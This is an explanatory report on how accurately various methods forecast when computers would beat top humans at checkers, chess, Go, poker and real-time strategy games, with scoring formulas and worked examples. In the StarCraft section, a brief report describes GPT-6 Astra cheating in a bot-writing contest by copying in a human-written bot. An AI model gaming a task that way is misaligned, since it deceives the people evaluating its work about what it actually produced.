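# How well different forecasting methods predicted when computers would win at games

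## The milestones, the five methods and how a forecast is scored

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, programmers, grandmasters and gamblers have tried to forecast when a computer would beat the best human players at games such as chess, checkers and Go. Their estimates ranged from a few years to a century. Games are a good test of forecasting because the rules stay fixed, the results are public, and the standard of the best human players changes slowly. Computers have now beaten the best humans at checkers, chess, Go and several forms of poker. Whether they have done so at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 depends on what counts as a win.

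Forecasters used five methods to predict when computers would win at games. Some worked from the growth of computing speed, some extrapolated from the ratings of past programs, and others relied on their own judgement, on polls or on the odds people would accept in a bet. Comparing the accuracy of these methods requires an agreed list of milestones, a clear description of each method and a way to score forecasts.

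### The events and their dates

A milestone is a stated result against human players, such as a program beating the world champion in a match. Its reference date is the single date used for when that happened. Some milestones have more than one possible date, and the choice can change a forecaster's score.

| Game | Milestone | Reference date | Rival dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook takes the man-machine world title from Marion Tinsley | August 1994 | 2007 (game solved) |
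| Chess | Deep Blue beats world champion Garry Kasparov in a match | May 1997 | None in serious use |
| Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap | March 2016 | October 2015, May 2017 |
| Poker, two players, fixed bet sizes | Researchers essentially solve the game | January 2015 | None in serious use |
| Poker, two players, free bet sizes | Libratus beats four professionals | January 2017 | None in serious use |
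| Poker, six players, free bet sizes | Pluribus beats professionals | July 2019 (publication) | None in serious use |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champions under simplified rules | April 2019 | Still open under full rules |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar reaches the top league with limits on speed and view | October 2019 (publication) | December 2018; still open if the best players must lose |

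Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, lost its first title match against Tinsley in 1992 by four wins to two. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were draws, and then Tinsley resigned the match and the title because of his health. He died eight months later. Because Chinook became champion without winning a game in that match, a strict judge might date the milestone later than 1994. That date could hardly be more than three years later, since Chinook lost no game after 1994 and was rated 200 points above the highest-rated human when its makers retired it in 1997.

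Solving a game is a different achievement from beating its champion. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, defines three grades of solving: knowing who wins with perfect play but not how, having a winning or drawing strategy from the opening position, and having one from every legal position. Checkers reached the second grade in 2007, thirteen years after Chinook won the title, when Chinook's makers proved that perfect play leads to a draw. They stored the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces and ran enough searches to connect the opening to those positions. The gap is wider in Go, where Müller still listed solving a 6×6 board, against the usual 19×19, as a near-term challenge in 2023. Forecasts that a game will be solved therefore need to be scored separately from forecasts that a champion will lose.

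Poker is the only game here with a reference date that comes from solving the game. In the two-player version with fixed bet sizes (heads-up limit hold'em), a player faces about 3×10¹⁴ distinct decision points. A cluster of 200 machines took 68.5 days to compute a strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of play against it would not be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it fell short. This milestone therefore doesn't require a match against a human. Libratus beat four professionals without fixed bet sizes in January 2017, and Pluribus also beat professionals without fixed bet sizes, at six-player tables, in work published in July 2019. A forecast about "poker" could refer to any of these, so the row that applies depends on the forecast's original wording.

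Chess has the clearest date of the milestones. IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch with two wins, three draws and a loss. The rematch was a short exhibition, and people still argue about how strong the machine was, but they accept 1997 as the date.

The Go milestone could be dated to any of three matches won by AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind. The list of human-computer games at computer-go.info shows that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of the second rank (2 dan), 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, who held the top professional rank, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Fan Hui was well below the best players, so 2015 is too early for a milestone about beating them. March 2016 is the better date for most forecasts, because they concerned a match on even terms against a leading professional such as Lee.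 Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 because Ke Jie was the top-ranked player at the time, which is also defensible.

Dota 2 is a team game with five players on each side. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) lists what made the program's task easier than the ordinary game: simplified rules, a restricted choice of heroes, hard-coded routines for some parts of play, and no need to view the map through a camera. The date is firm, but the milestone is a win at a simplified version of Dota 2.

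### What AlphaStar won

StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, is the hard case. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, all without taking turns, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Speed matters a great deal, so a machine can beat a person by clicking faster as well as by making better decisions.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first beat professionals in December 2018, winning 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). Every game was on the same map and was Protoss against Protoss, a faction TLO did not play professionally. AlphaStar could also take in the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. In January 2019, MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days.

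DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 277 actions per minute against MaNa's 390. Players objected that averages were the wrong measure, and the evidence mostly supports them. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined five-second bursts in these games and in 15 games between professionals. MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he was switching between groups of units to little purpose, while AlphaStar's came in battles. Human professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa could not confidently find a peak above 400 to 450 after excluding spurious clicks. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar needed a perfectly accurate burst of nearly 500. Korzekwa concluded that speed probably decided the match, but that this is harder to prove than the critics supposed.

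The second version of AlphaStar addressed much of this. Vinyals and colleagues gave it a camera, capped it at 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and let it play all three factions. It averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, depending on the faction, compared with 234 to 317 for human players. From July 2019 it played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. Its final ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, judged the new conditions fair. DeepMind (2019) called the program the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without game restrictions.

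AlphaStar reached the top league, but all its factions rated below TLO. As a check on their method, Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating from his last 200 games and got 6,334. AlphaStar's best faction reached 6,275 and its worst 5,835. By their formula for converting rating gaps into winning chances, the best would beat TLO in about 46% of games and the worst in about 19%. The final ratings are based on 30 games per faction, played on four of the seven maps then in use. Because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the test could not show whether a professional who played AlphaStar repeatedly would find a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

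Observers interpreted the result differently. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected an essentially superhuman program for another couple of years, while Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai* said that AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best. People posting after franzji (2019) in a StarCraft forum thread report that AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's top players, 4–1 at the BlizzCon fan convention in November 2019. They say he didn't have his own equipment or his usual key settings, and some of them rated the program's play as poor. Because this was a casual booth game documented in forum posts, it can't be used to set a reference date.

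Nothing published up to early October 2026 seems to have settled the matter. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tested an agent trained for 57 days against four people from the top two leagues, who were strong players but not champions. Review articles have, if anything, overstated AlphaStar's record. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that AlphaStar "dominates" one-on-one play, which goes beyond the ratings above. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) says AlphaStar beat professionals in tournaments, but DeepMind arranged the matches itself.

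Language models have since played StarCraft, but at a lower level. In *JEV-Star* (2026), a controller guided by GPT-6 won two games against the game's strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. DeepMind had placed that opponent at around the level of a human in the gold league, the third lowest of seven. In a contest called StarSkirmish, models have an hour to write StarCraft bots, which then play each other and human-written bots, but no human professionals. 24tv's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру* reports that GPT-6 Astra, unable to get ahead, copied in a strong bot that a human had released in 2020. Lane (2026) covered the same episode in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*.

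In October 2019, a program reached Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II under limits on its speed and view. A forecast that a program would beat the best players on terms they would accept has not yet come true.

### Five ways to arrive at a date

Hardware extrapolation predicts the year in which a machine should be fast enough to match the champion. It uses the speed of computers, the rate at which that speed grows, and a measured or assumed gain in playing strength for each doubling of speed. In chess the gain often takes the form of extra plies (a ply is one move by one player), since a faster machine can look further ahead.

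In a rating-curve fit, the forecaster plots the strength of the best programs year by year, extends a line or curve through the points, and reads off the date when it crosses the level of the best humans. The method does not model what makes the programs stronger.

In individual expert judgement, one person makes a forecast from what they know about the game and the programs. They follow no stated rule for weighing that knowledge, so nobody else can rerun the calculation. The forecast may be a date, a range or a remark such as "not in my lifetime".

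A survey asks many practitioners the same question and summarizes their answers, usually by the median. Some surveys ask what year an event will happen, and others ask for the probability that it will happen within ten or twenty years. Wording matters a good deal. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when a result would be feasible for a leading laboratory that chose to pursue it, which can be well before anyone tries.

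In bets and prediction markets, people risk money on their forecasts. These methods give the probability that a program will win by a fixed deadline, but don't predict the date of the win. A price of 25 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if a program wins by December implies a roughly 25% chance of a win by then.

The methods overlap, since an expert may have a rating curve in mind and a bettor may have read the surveys. It therefore makes sense to classify each forecast by the basis its author gave.

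A forecast also has to exist before the event. Many articles chart decades of chess ratings with a straight line that reaches Kasparov in 1997. Such a chart can show how progress went, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted the date, because the person drawing it already knows where the line must end. Suppose a program is rated 2000 at the start, 2300 after five years and 2400 after ten, and the champion is rated 2800. A line through the first two points reaches the champion's rating in year 13, a line through the first and last points in year 20, and a line through the last two in year 30. Before the event, there is no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over the others. Afterwards, one of them will look obviously right, and that's the one that gets printed. This report therefore scores only forecasts published before the event, with their choice of data already made.

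### Measuring strength

Two of the methods need a scale of playing strength. Chess and checkers use the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the gap between two players gives the score that each should expect. If D is the number of points by which one player leads, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A side with a 200-point rating lead, like Chinook's over the best human in 1997, should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76% of the available points.

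The formula can also estimate a rating difference from results, but a short match establishes little. Deep Blue's 3½ points out of 6 against Kasparov correspond to a 58-point lead. If it had lost one of the games it won, the same calculation would put it 58 points behind. A program may therefore win a match some time before or after it becomes the stronger player. A rating curve is used to predict when the program becomes stronger, while a bet usually depends on when it wins a match.

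Grace uses this sort of reasoning to argue for 2017 in Go. A version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May, a lead of about 363 Elo points. So even if the May version was 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, and would have won only 11% of games against him, the October version would have been his equal.

Ratings from different systems are not directly comparable. Vinyals and colleagues rate AlphaStar's training versions on a scale they call Elo, but their formula uses e (about 2.72) where the chess formula uses 10, so a 200-point lead on their scale means an expected score of about 0.62.

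In Go, the gap between two players can be measured by the number of handicap stones, extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before play begins, that makes the game even. The games at computer-go.info show the gap between programs and top professionals closing. In July 2010 Chun-Hsun Chou, a professional of the top rank (9 dan), gave programs seven stones and won both his games. By March 2012 the program Zen had beaten Masaki Takemiya, also 9 dan, with five stones and then with four. In March 2016, about a week after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with no handicap, Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi with three. The reference date is based on the best program in the world, and anyone following the other programs would have thought that computers were still several stones weaker than top professionals.

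In Go matches between people and computers, the human now receives the handicap stones. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with two handicap stones. The stones were worth about 18.5 points at the start of a game. Shin said before the match that an even game against AI was impossible to win at present (*World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, International Business Times).

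Handicap figures also need care because a human who studies a program's habits can beat it even after giving it a very large handicap. In 1995 the program HandTalk, with 13 stones, beat two of three strong amateurs who had each played it only once before. In 1998 a far weaker amateur, Jean-loup Gailly, gave it 20 stones and won, after playing many games to find its weak points, though he may have had a weaker, commercial version. According to the list at computer-go.info, this kind of practice can be worth an estimated nine stones or more, but much less against programs from 2008 onwards, whose play has a large random element.

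### Scoring a forecast

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it names. The actual wait is the time between making it and the reference date. The timing error compares the two:

timing error = log₂(forecast wait ÷ actual wait)

If someone in 1980 expects a result in 10 years and it takes 20, the ratio of the forecast wait to the actual wait is one half, and the timing error is −1. A forecast of 40 years would have given an error of +1. An error of zero means the forecast was exactly right, a negative error means the forecaster expected the event too early, and each whole step away from zero means the forecast was off by another factor of two.

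The ratio between the predicted and actual wait is a better measure of a forecast's error than the difference in years. If one person said 10 years when the answer was 20, and another said 1 year when the answer was 5, the second missed by fewer years but was wrong by a factor of five, while the first was wrong by a factor of two. Differences in years also treat early and late misses unequally, because a forecast can be too short by at most the whole wait but too long by any amount. Judging a whole method requires both the average of the signed errors, which shows whether it leans towards optimism or pessimism, and the average of their sizes. A method that scores −1 and +1 has a signed average of zero, even though each forecast is wrong by a factor of two.

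The ratio has its own weakness, which is that disputes over a milestone's date affect the scores of short-range forecasts much more than those of long-range ones. A Go forecast of 40 years made in March 1996 would score +1 against the reference date of March 2016, and +1.03 or +0.92 against the rival dates of October 2015 and May 2017. A forecast of 4 years made in March 2014 would also score +1 against the reference date, but +1.34 or +0.34 against the rival dates.

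Probability forecasts need a different measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

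Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p, so stating any other number worsens the expected score. However, a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. A forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 30% chance against Lee Sedol scores 0.49, which looks bad, but 30% may have been the right probability.

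Many forecasts set a limit without naming a date. "At most five years" rules out a longer wait but doesn't distinguish between one year and four. If the event takes 20 years, the timing error is −2 or lower, because even five years, the most generous reading, is too short by a factor of four. If it takes three, the forecast was right, but its timing error can't be calculated. Recording a zero would be a mistake, since "at most a thousand years" would get the same score. "At least ten years" works the other way round, so an event after five years gives an error of +1 or more. It is fairest to report these errors as bounds and leave them out of the averages.

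Some forecasts are unresolved because nobody has tried what they describe. The StarCraft question in the 2016 survey, as Korzekwa points out, was about a program that sees only video of the screen, but AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties. Other forecasts are unresolved because the event hasn't happened yet, but they still provide information about accuracy. If a forecaster said in 2006 that an event was ten years away and it hadn't happened by 2026, the timing error is already −1 or lower and falls further each year. Leaving out such cases would make methods that tend to predict events too early look more accurate than they are, because their worst misses are the events that still haven't happened.

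## Extrapolating from faster hardware

A hardware forecast for chess multiplies a few numbers together. The forecaster takes the rating gap between the best program and the champion and divides it by the points that a program gains from searching one ply deeper. That gives the number of extra plies the program needs. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so the plies convert into doublings of computing speed, and the doublings into years. In symbols,

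wait = T × log₂(b) × D ÷ g

where D is the rating gap, g is the gain in points per ply, b is the factor by which each ply multiplies the work, and T is the time that computers take to double in speed.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an article by the builders of Carnegie Mellon University's chess machine Deep Thought, gives typical values. A chess position offers about 38 moves, but alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot change the final choice, so searching one ply (one player's move) deeper takes only about six times as much computation. Each extra ply had added about 200 points to a program's rating. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points. If speed doubles every two years and the best program trails the champion by 400 points, it needs two more plies, or 5.2 doublings, and should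 catch up in a little over ten years.

An error in any of the four numbers directly affects the forecast date. If speed doubles every 18 months but the forecaster assumed two years, that alone adds 0.4 to the timing error. The formula also has no term for better programming, because b and g describe the program on the day of the forecast.

### What a doubling buys in chess

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Monty Newborn compared the number of positions different programs searched with their tournament results. His rule was that each doubling of speed added 100 rating points, or about 250 points per ply if each ply multiplies the work by 5.5. But the programs differed in more than speed, so the comparison could not show how much of the gain came from the hardware.

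Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories got round this by having Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play copies of itself that searched to different depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarizes the results. In Thompson's first experiment, in 1982, each version from 4 to 8 plies played 20 games against the version one ply shallower, and each extra ply added 246 points on average. The second, with Joe Condon in 1983, covered 4 to 9 plies in 300 games. Each extra ply added 217 points on average, though the gains may have been smaller from 6 plies onwards.

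Twenty games is a small sample. In the first experiment, Belle searching four plies scored 5½ out of 20 against Belle searching five, a gap of 168 rating points. By the margin-of-error formula Heinz uses, the true gap could have been anywhere from about 20 to 425 points. He judged that no self-play experiment published before his own had enough games to measure the gain reliably, and that each match needed at least 1,000.

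Heinz then played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Going from 6 to 7 plies added 169 points, while going from 11 to 12 added only 84. The deeper version's loss rate stayed near 11% as depth increased, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% and its draws rose from 31% to 52%. Heinz was 95% confident that the gain from an extra ply was smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, but he could not say exactly how much smaller, and he tested only one program.

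The draws suggest that the gain shrinks because both sides make fewer mistakes, so searching an extra ply finds fewer to exploit, and because no program can play better than perfectly. It is harder to say where the curve flattens. Newborn and Robert Hyatt found in 1997 that the program Crafty still switched to a new best move in 15% to 17% of positions at depths of 9 to 14 plies, and that this rate hardly fell with depth. The gain therefore more likely shrank because the new moves were smaller improvements than because deeper searches found fewer of them.

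The gain also depends on the program. In 1990 the makers of Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, measured a gain of 195 rating points per ply for Hitech and 232 for Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed. The difference could be chance, since each match had only 16 games, but a program that can recognize a problem in a position from its chess knowledge should have less need to find it by searching.

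By 2008 a doubling of processor speed added much less than Newborn's 100 points. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that ratings rose by an average of 120 points when the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and 64-bit software. In other tests, each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points and the move to 64 bits added about 30, which leaves 0 to 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points per doubling.

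Forecasters also often overstated the gain from faster hardware because they credited it with all of the programs' improvement. David Levy and Newborn supported the figure of 200 points per ply by showing that the best programs gained that much for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this assumes the software did not improve in those eleven years. She estimates that chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades and that hardware accounts for about half of the gain, though she calls the evidence very noisy.

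Overestimating the gain from each doubling of hardware speed can make a forecast more accurate. If the forecaster also assumes that nobody will write a better program, the inflated estimate makes up for this by including gains from future programming. With the same assumption, a forecast based on the gain from speed alone will give a date that is far too late.

### Two forecasts for chess from 1990

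In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by the end of the decade. He later said he had looked at how many moves ahead a player must see to reach that level, and he modeled progress as growth in computing power. Kurzweil (1993) gives the starting ratings as 2400 for the leading program, Hitech, and 2800 for the human champion. This is the same 400-point gap as in the worked example, whose answer of about ten years agrees with his prediction.

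Kurzweil's forecast was right, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, within his limit. Because the forecast set a limit rather than a date, it has no timing error. If it were treated as a prediction for the end of 1999 and counted from mid-1990, its error would be about +0.5. Kurzweil was a little lucky with his inputs, because Hitech was not the strongest machine of 1990. Deep Thought had a US Chess Federation rating of 2552, and its results since August 1988 corresponded to a rating above 2600. Starting from 2600, the same arithmetic gives about five years and an error of −0.4.

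Deep Thought's makers, three of whom had joined IBM, based their forecast on the design of its successor instead of a doubling time. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second, and the new machine would combine 1,000 custom chips to examine a billion. A thousandfold increase in speed would let it search nearly four plies deeper, which Hsu and colleagues estimated was worth about 800 rating points. If the relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would be rated 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected speed alone to seriously challenge the champion, and thought that speed plus other planned improvements would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

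The actual wait from October 1990 was 6.6 years. The timing error is −1.9 if the predicted date is taken as mid-1992, and still −1.6 if it is taken as the last day of that year. On a lenient reading, "perhaps as soon as" gives only the earliest possible date, which a win in 1997 doesn't contradict.

Most of the delay came from building the machine. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu writes that the main work on the new chip began in 1992, when the finished machine was supposed to play its first game. The first chip came out in 1995, in time for the match that Kasparov won in 1996, and the second in 1997. According to Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), the winning machine had 480 chips, fewer than half the number planned.

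The 3400 figure drew criticism at once. Pierre Nolot, commenting on the French translation, pointed out that a machine rated so far above Kasparov would win almost every game of a 25-game match, so it made no sense to speak only of a challenge. Alliot (1990) relayed the objection to an online chess newsgroup in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Feng-hsiung Hsu replied there two days later that the number came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team's reservations were fairly obvious in the English text.

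Nolot had a point about the arithmetic. A 500-point lead means an expected score of 95%, or 5.7 points out of 6, but Deep Blue scored 3½ against Kasparov in 1997. The result doesn't refute the estimate of 200 points per ply, because the machine had fewer chips than the plan assumed and six games is a small sample, but it does suggest that the team were wise to claim less than their formula implied.

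Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, published after the match, charts computer chess ratings rising with computing power, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. These end points give 82 points per doubling, close to the 1990 figure of 77, but the rise also reflects forty years of better programming.

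Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had about 3% of the processing power of a human brain, and suggested that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. On that reading, the result supported his scale for comparing brains with computers. But almost any percentage could have been explained the same way, and nobody had proposed the 3% figure before Deep Blue won. A machine with the full power of a brain would have needed 33 times Deep Blue's speed, so a forecaster who waited for one would have waited about ten more years, at one doubling every two years. This report doesn't score the chart because it was fitted to a known result.

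### Why speed did little for Go

According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power did little to strengthen Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, even though processors kept doubling in power every two years. Go programs could not use the extra power to search deeper with alpha-beta pruning, as chess programs did.

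Alpha-beta search needs a quick and fairly reliable score for the position at the end of each line. In chess, counting the pieces on each side gives a useful score. In Go, every stone looks the same, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can capture it, which may take dozens of moves to find out. If the scores are poor, searching further ahead only produces more poor scores.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006, avoids the problem. As IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explains, the program skips the evaluation and relies on sequences of random moves. It keeps a tree of the positions it has looked at, with a record of wins for every move. To choose which line to explore next in the most common version, called UCT, it picks the move with the highest value of

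w/n + c √(ln N ÷ n)

where w is the number of wins from the n games that began with that move, N is the number of games played from the position so far, and c is a constant. When the program reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, plays random moves to the end of the game, sees who won and updates the records on the way back. After thousands of rounds it plays the move it has tried most.

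The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose one move has won 60 games out of 100 and another 5 out of 10, with c set to 1. The first move scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second move next. If that move keeps losing, its score soon falls below the first move's.

More computing power helps this method because each extra game makes the win rates more reliable, and many processors can play games at the same time. Grace reports a 2008 study of the programs MoGo and FatMan in which doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program with twice the computing power beat its slower copy about 65% of the time.

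In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) wrote that he believed a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years using the kind of brute-force search that Deep Blue used. He was setting up a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to design hardware for Go. Monte Carlo techniques had recently done well on the small 9×9 board, but he had a hunch that they would not matter much in beating the best humans on the full board.

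AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 8.4 years later, within the predicted limit. If the limit were treated as a predicted date, it would score about +0.25. The forecast was wrong about the mechanism, since AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights). The timing error doesn't show whether a forecast was accurate because of sound reasoning or luck.

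Go programmers already had evidence against the proposal, and some of it came up in the replies to Shriver (2007), *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, on the computer-go mailing list. Benjamin Teuber complained that Hsu had ignored how hard it is to decide which groups of stones survive and to build an evaluation from that. Others had tried null-move pruning, which cuts off a line early if the player would still be doing well after passing. Erik van der Werf found that it shrank the search but consistently made his program weaker. Magnus Persson's program searched deeper with it, but he never saw it play any better. One member defended Hsu's hunch about Monte Carlo methods, fairly pointing out that nobody had yet shown that they could do the job.

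### Hearn's 32 years

In August 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-core supercomputer, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, then calculated how long it would be before a program won without one. Hearn posted the calculation to the computer-go list again in February 2009, along with a poll of its members.

One of MoGo's programmers had told Hearn that doubling the computation let the program win 63% of its games against the slower version, and that this had so far remained true as power increased. On the Elo scale, 63% is a lead of 92 points. Hearn took it to be worth about half a handicap stone, so a full stone needed two doublings, or four years if power doubled every two years. Kim had estimated that a game with eight stones would be hard for him. Gaining eight stones would take 32 years, by which time a machine would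 have 4⁸, or about 65,000, times the power of the one that beat Kim. On these assumptions, the program would equal Kim in August 2040.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after about 7.6 years, which gives a timing error of +2.1 (+2.2 or +1.9 on the rival dates).

Hearn acknowledged that his calculation was optimistic in assuming that the 63% would hold indefinitely, particularly against opponents other than a weaker copy of the same program. He also acknowledged that it was pessimistic in assuming that the Monte Carlo technique would not improve. He thought better algorithms might save a decade, which would still have left an error of about +1.5. He said that 32 years seemed surprisingly long when ten felt reasonable. A forecast of ten years would have scored +0.4, a much smaller error than that of his calculation.

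The second premise failed. At Hearn's rate, hardware would have doubled 3.8 times in 7.6 years, a gain of just under two of the eight stones. The rest had to come from better programs and bigger budgets. Better programs contributed a good deal on their own, since Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap in the same month as AlphaGo's match. The optimistic assumption was also wrong, because the gain per doubling shrinks as programs improve, but correcting it would have pushed the predicted date beyond 2040.

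Hearn relied on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the computing power that a given sum of money buys, but companies can also get more computing power by spending more. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors in October 2015, according to computer-go.info. Going from one graphics processor to 176 is about 7.5 doublings, which would take 15 years at Hearn's rate, but DeepMind could do it as soon as it chose to pay for them.

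Another member of the list had raised much of this in 2008. He replied that the largest computers had 65,000 processors or more, compared with MoGo's 800, that a doubling every 18 months alone would cut the 32 years to 24, and that new methods would appear within a decade. He guessed it would take closer to ten years than 32.

Hearn's 63% came from a program playing itself, so it included only the effect of speed, whereas the chess forecasters' 200 points per ply also included years of programming improvements. That is a large part of why his forecast date was so late and Kurzweil's was not.

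### A projection made the day before

The chain did better in March 2016, when Brundage applied it to an existing program in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Brundage started from DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different machines. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was rated about 2200, roughly level with the best earlier programs. The largest version, with 280, was rated well above 3000. Those tests allowed two seconds per move, and the match would allow far more, so Brundage extrapolated to the equivalent of about five minutes per move. This was 150 times the computation, or a little over seven doublings, and it raised the projected rating to around 3500, about Lee's level.

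He stated his assumption that returns to hardware would stay about the same at higher levels of skill, and conceded that they might not. He also expected DeepMind to have improved the program since the tests. Taking both into account, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won 4–1.

This was a good forecast, but of a different kind from the others. It gave no date, and it depended on test results that DeepMind had published only weeks earlier, so nobody could have made the same projection in 2008, or even in early 2015. One match is also weak evidence that his line was in the right place, because improvements to the program could have made up for a line that was too high.

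| Forecast | What it extrapolated | When it expected the win | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Kurzweil, 1990 | A 400-point gap and the growth of computing power | By the end of the decade | Right as a limit; about +0.5 if read as the end of 1999 |
| Chess, Hsu and colleagues, October 1990 | A thousandfold speed-up at 200 points per ply | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | −1.9 if read as mid-1992 |
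| Go, Hsu, October 2007 | Deep Blue's brute-force search | Within ten years | Right as a limit; about +0.25 if read as October 2017 |
| Go, Hearn, August 2008 | Eight stones at four years each | August 2040 | +2.1 |

Of the four, Hearn's calculation and the Deep Thought team's hope of 1992 come closest to naming a date. Each was wrong by a factor of about four, but in opposite directions, so their errors average out near zero. Two forecasts are too few to show whether the method tends to predict dates too early or too late. One was wrong because it left out the time it takes to build a machine, and the other because it left out the improvements people were making to the programs.

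### Checkers, poker and real-time strategy

All the dated forecasts above are for chess or Go, and the method suits other games less well. Checkers at least had the measurements. Heinz notes that Jonathan Schaeffer's team ran self-play experiments with Chinook, much as Thompson had done with Belle. But it would have been hard to turn those results into a date, because so many top-level checkers games are drawn, and Heinz's results with Fritz suggest that an extra ply barely changes the score when most games are drawn.

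Progress in two-player poker meant getting closer to perfect play. Looking further ahead was not the main obstacle, because the players' cards are hidden and the programmers who solved the fixed-bet version did their computing before play began. A forecaster could have used hardware trends to estimate when a cluster would be big enough to solve the game, but the estimate would have depended heavily on the algorithm, since a better one can cut the computation by a large factor.

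Another difficulty with StarCraft II is that a program must act in real time, so it can't simply think for longer. AlphaStar's developers put most of their computing power into training. To extend Hearn's kind of calculation to such a game, a forecaster would need to know how much each doubling of training improves a program's strength relative to human players. For most of the game's history, no program was close enough to the professionals for anyone to measure this improvement.

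## Fitting a curve to playing strength

A rating-curve fit extends the line of past program ratings until it reaches the best human's rating. If the program trails the champion by D points and the line rises r points a year, the program should catch up in D ÷ r years. For example, a program 400 points behind that gains 50 points a year should catch up in eight years.

The forecaster needs no theory of progress, because the slope includes whatever faster processors, better search methods and larger teams contributed. Hearn's Go calculation made the mistake of counting only the gain from speed. Grace attributes about half of the 50 points a year to hardware. A forecaster who counted only that half would expect the 400-point gap to take 16 years instead of eight, a timing error of +1 if the trend held.

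A forecaster who fits a line to past ratings has to assume that the same mixture of causes will keep producing the same yearly gain. The line cannot predict when a new technique, a rich sponsor or a ceiling on performance will change that gain.

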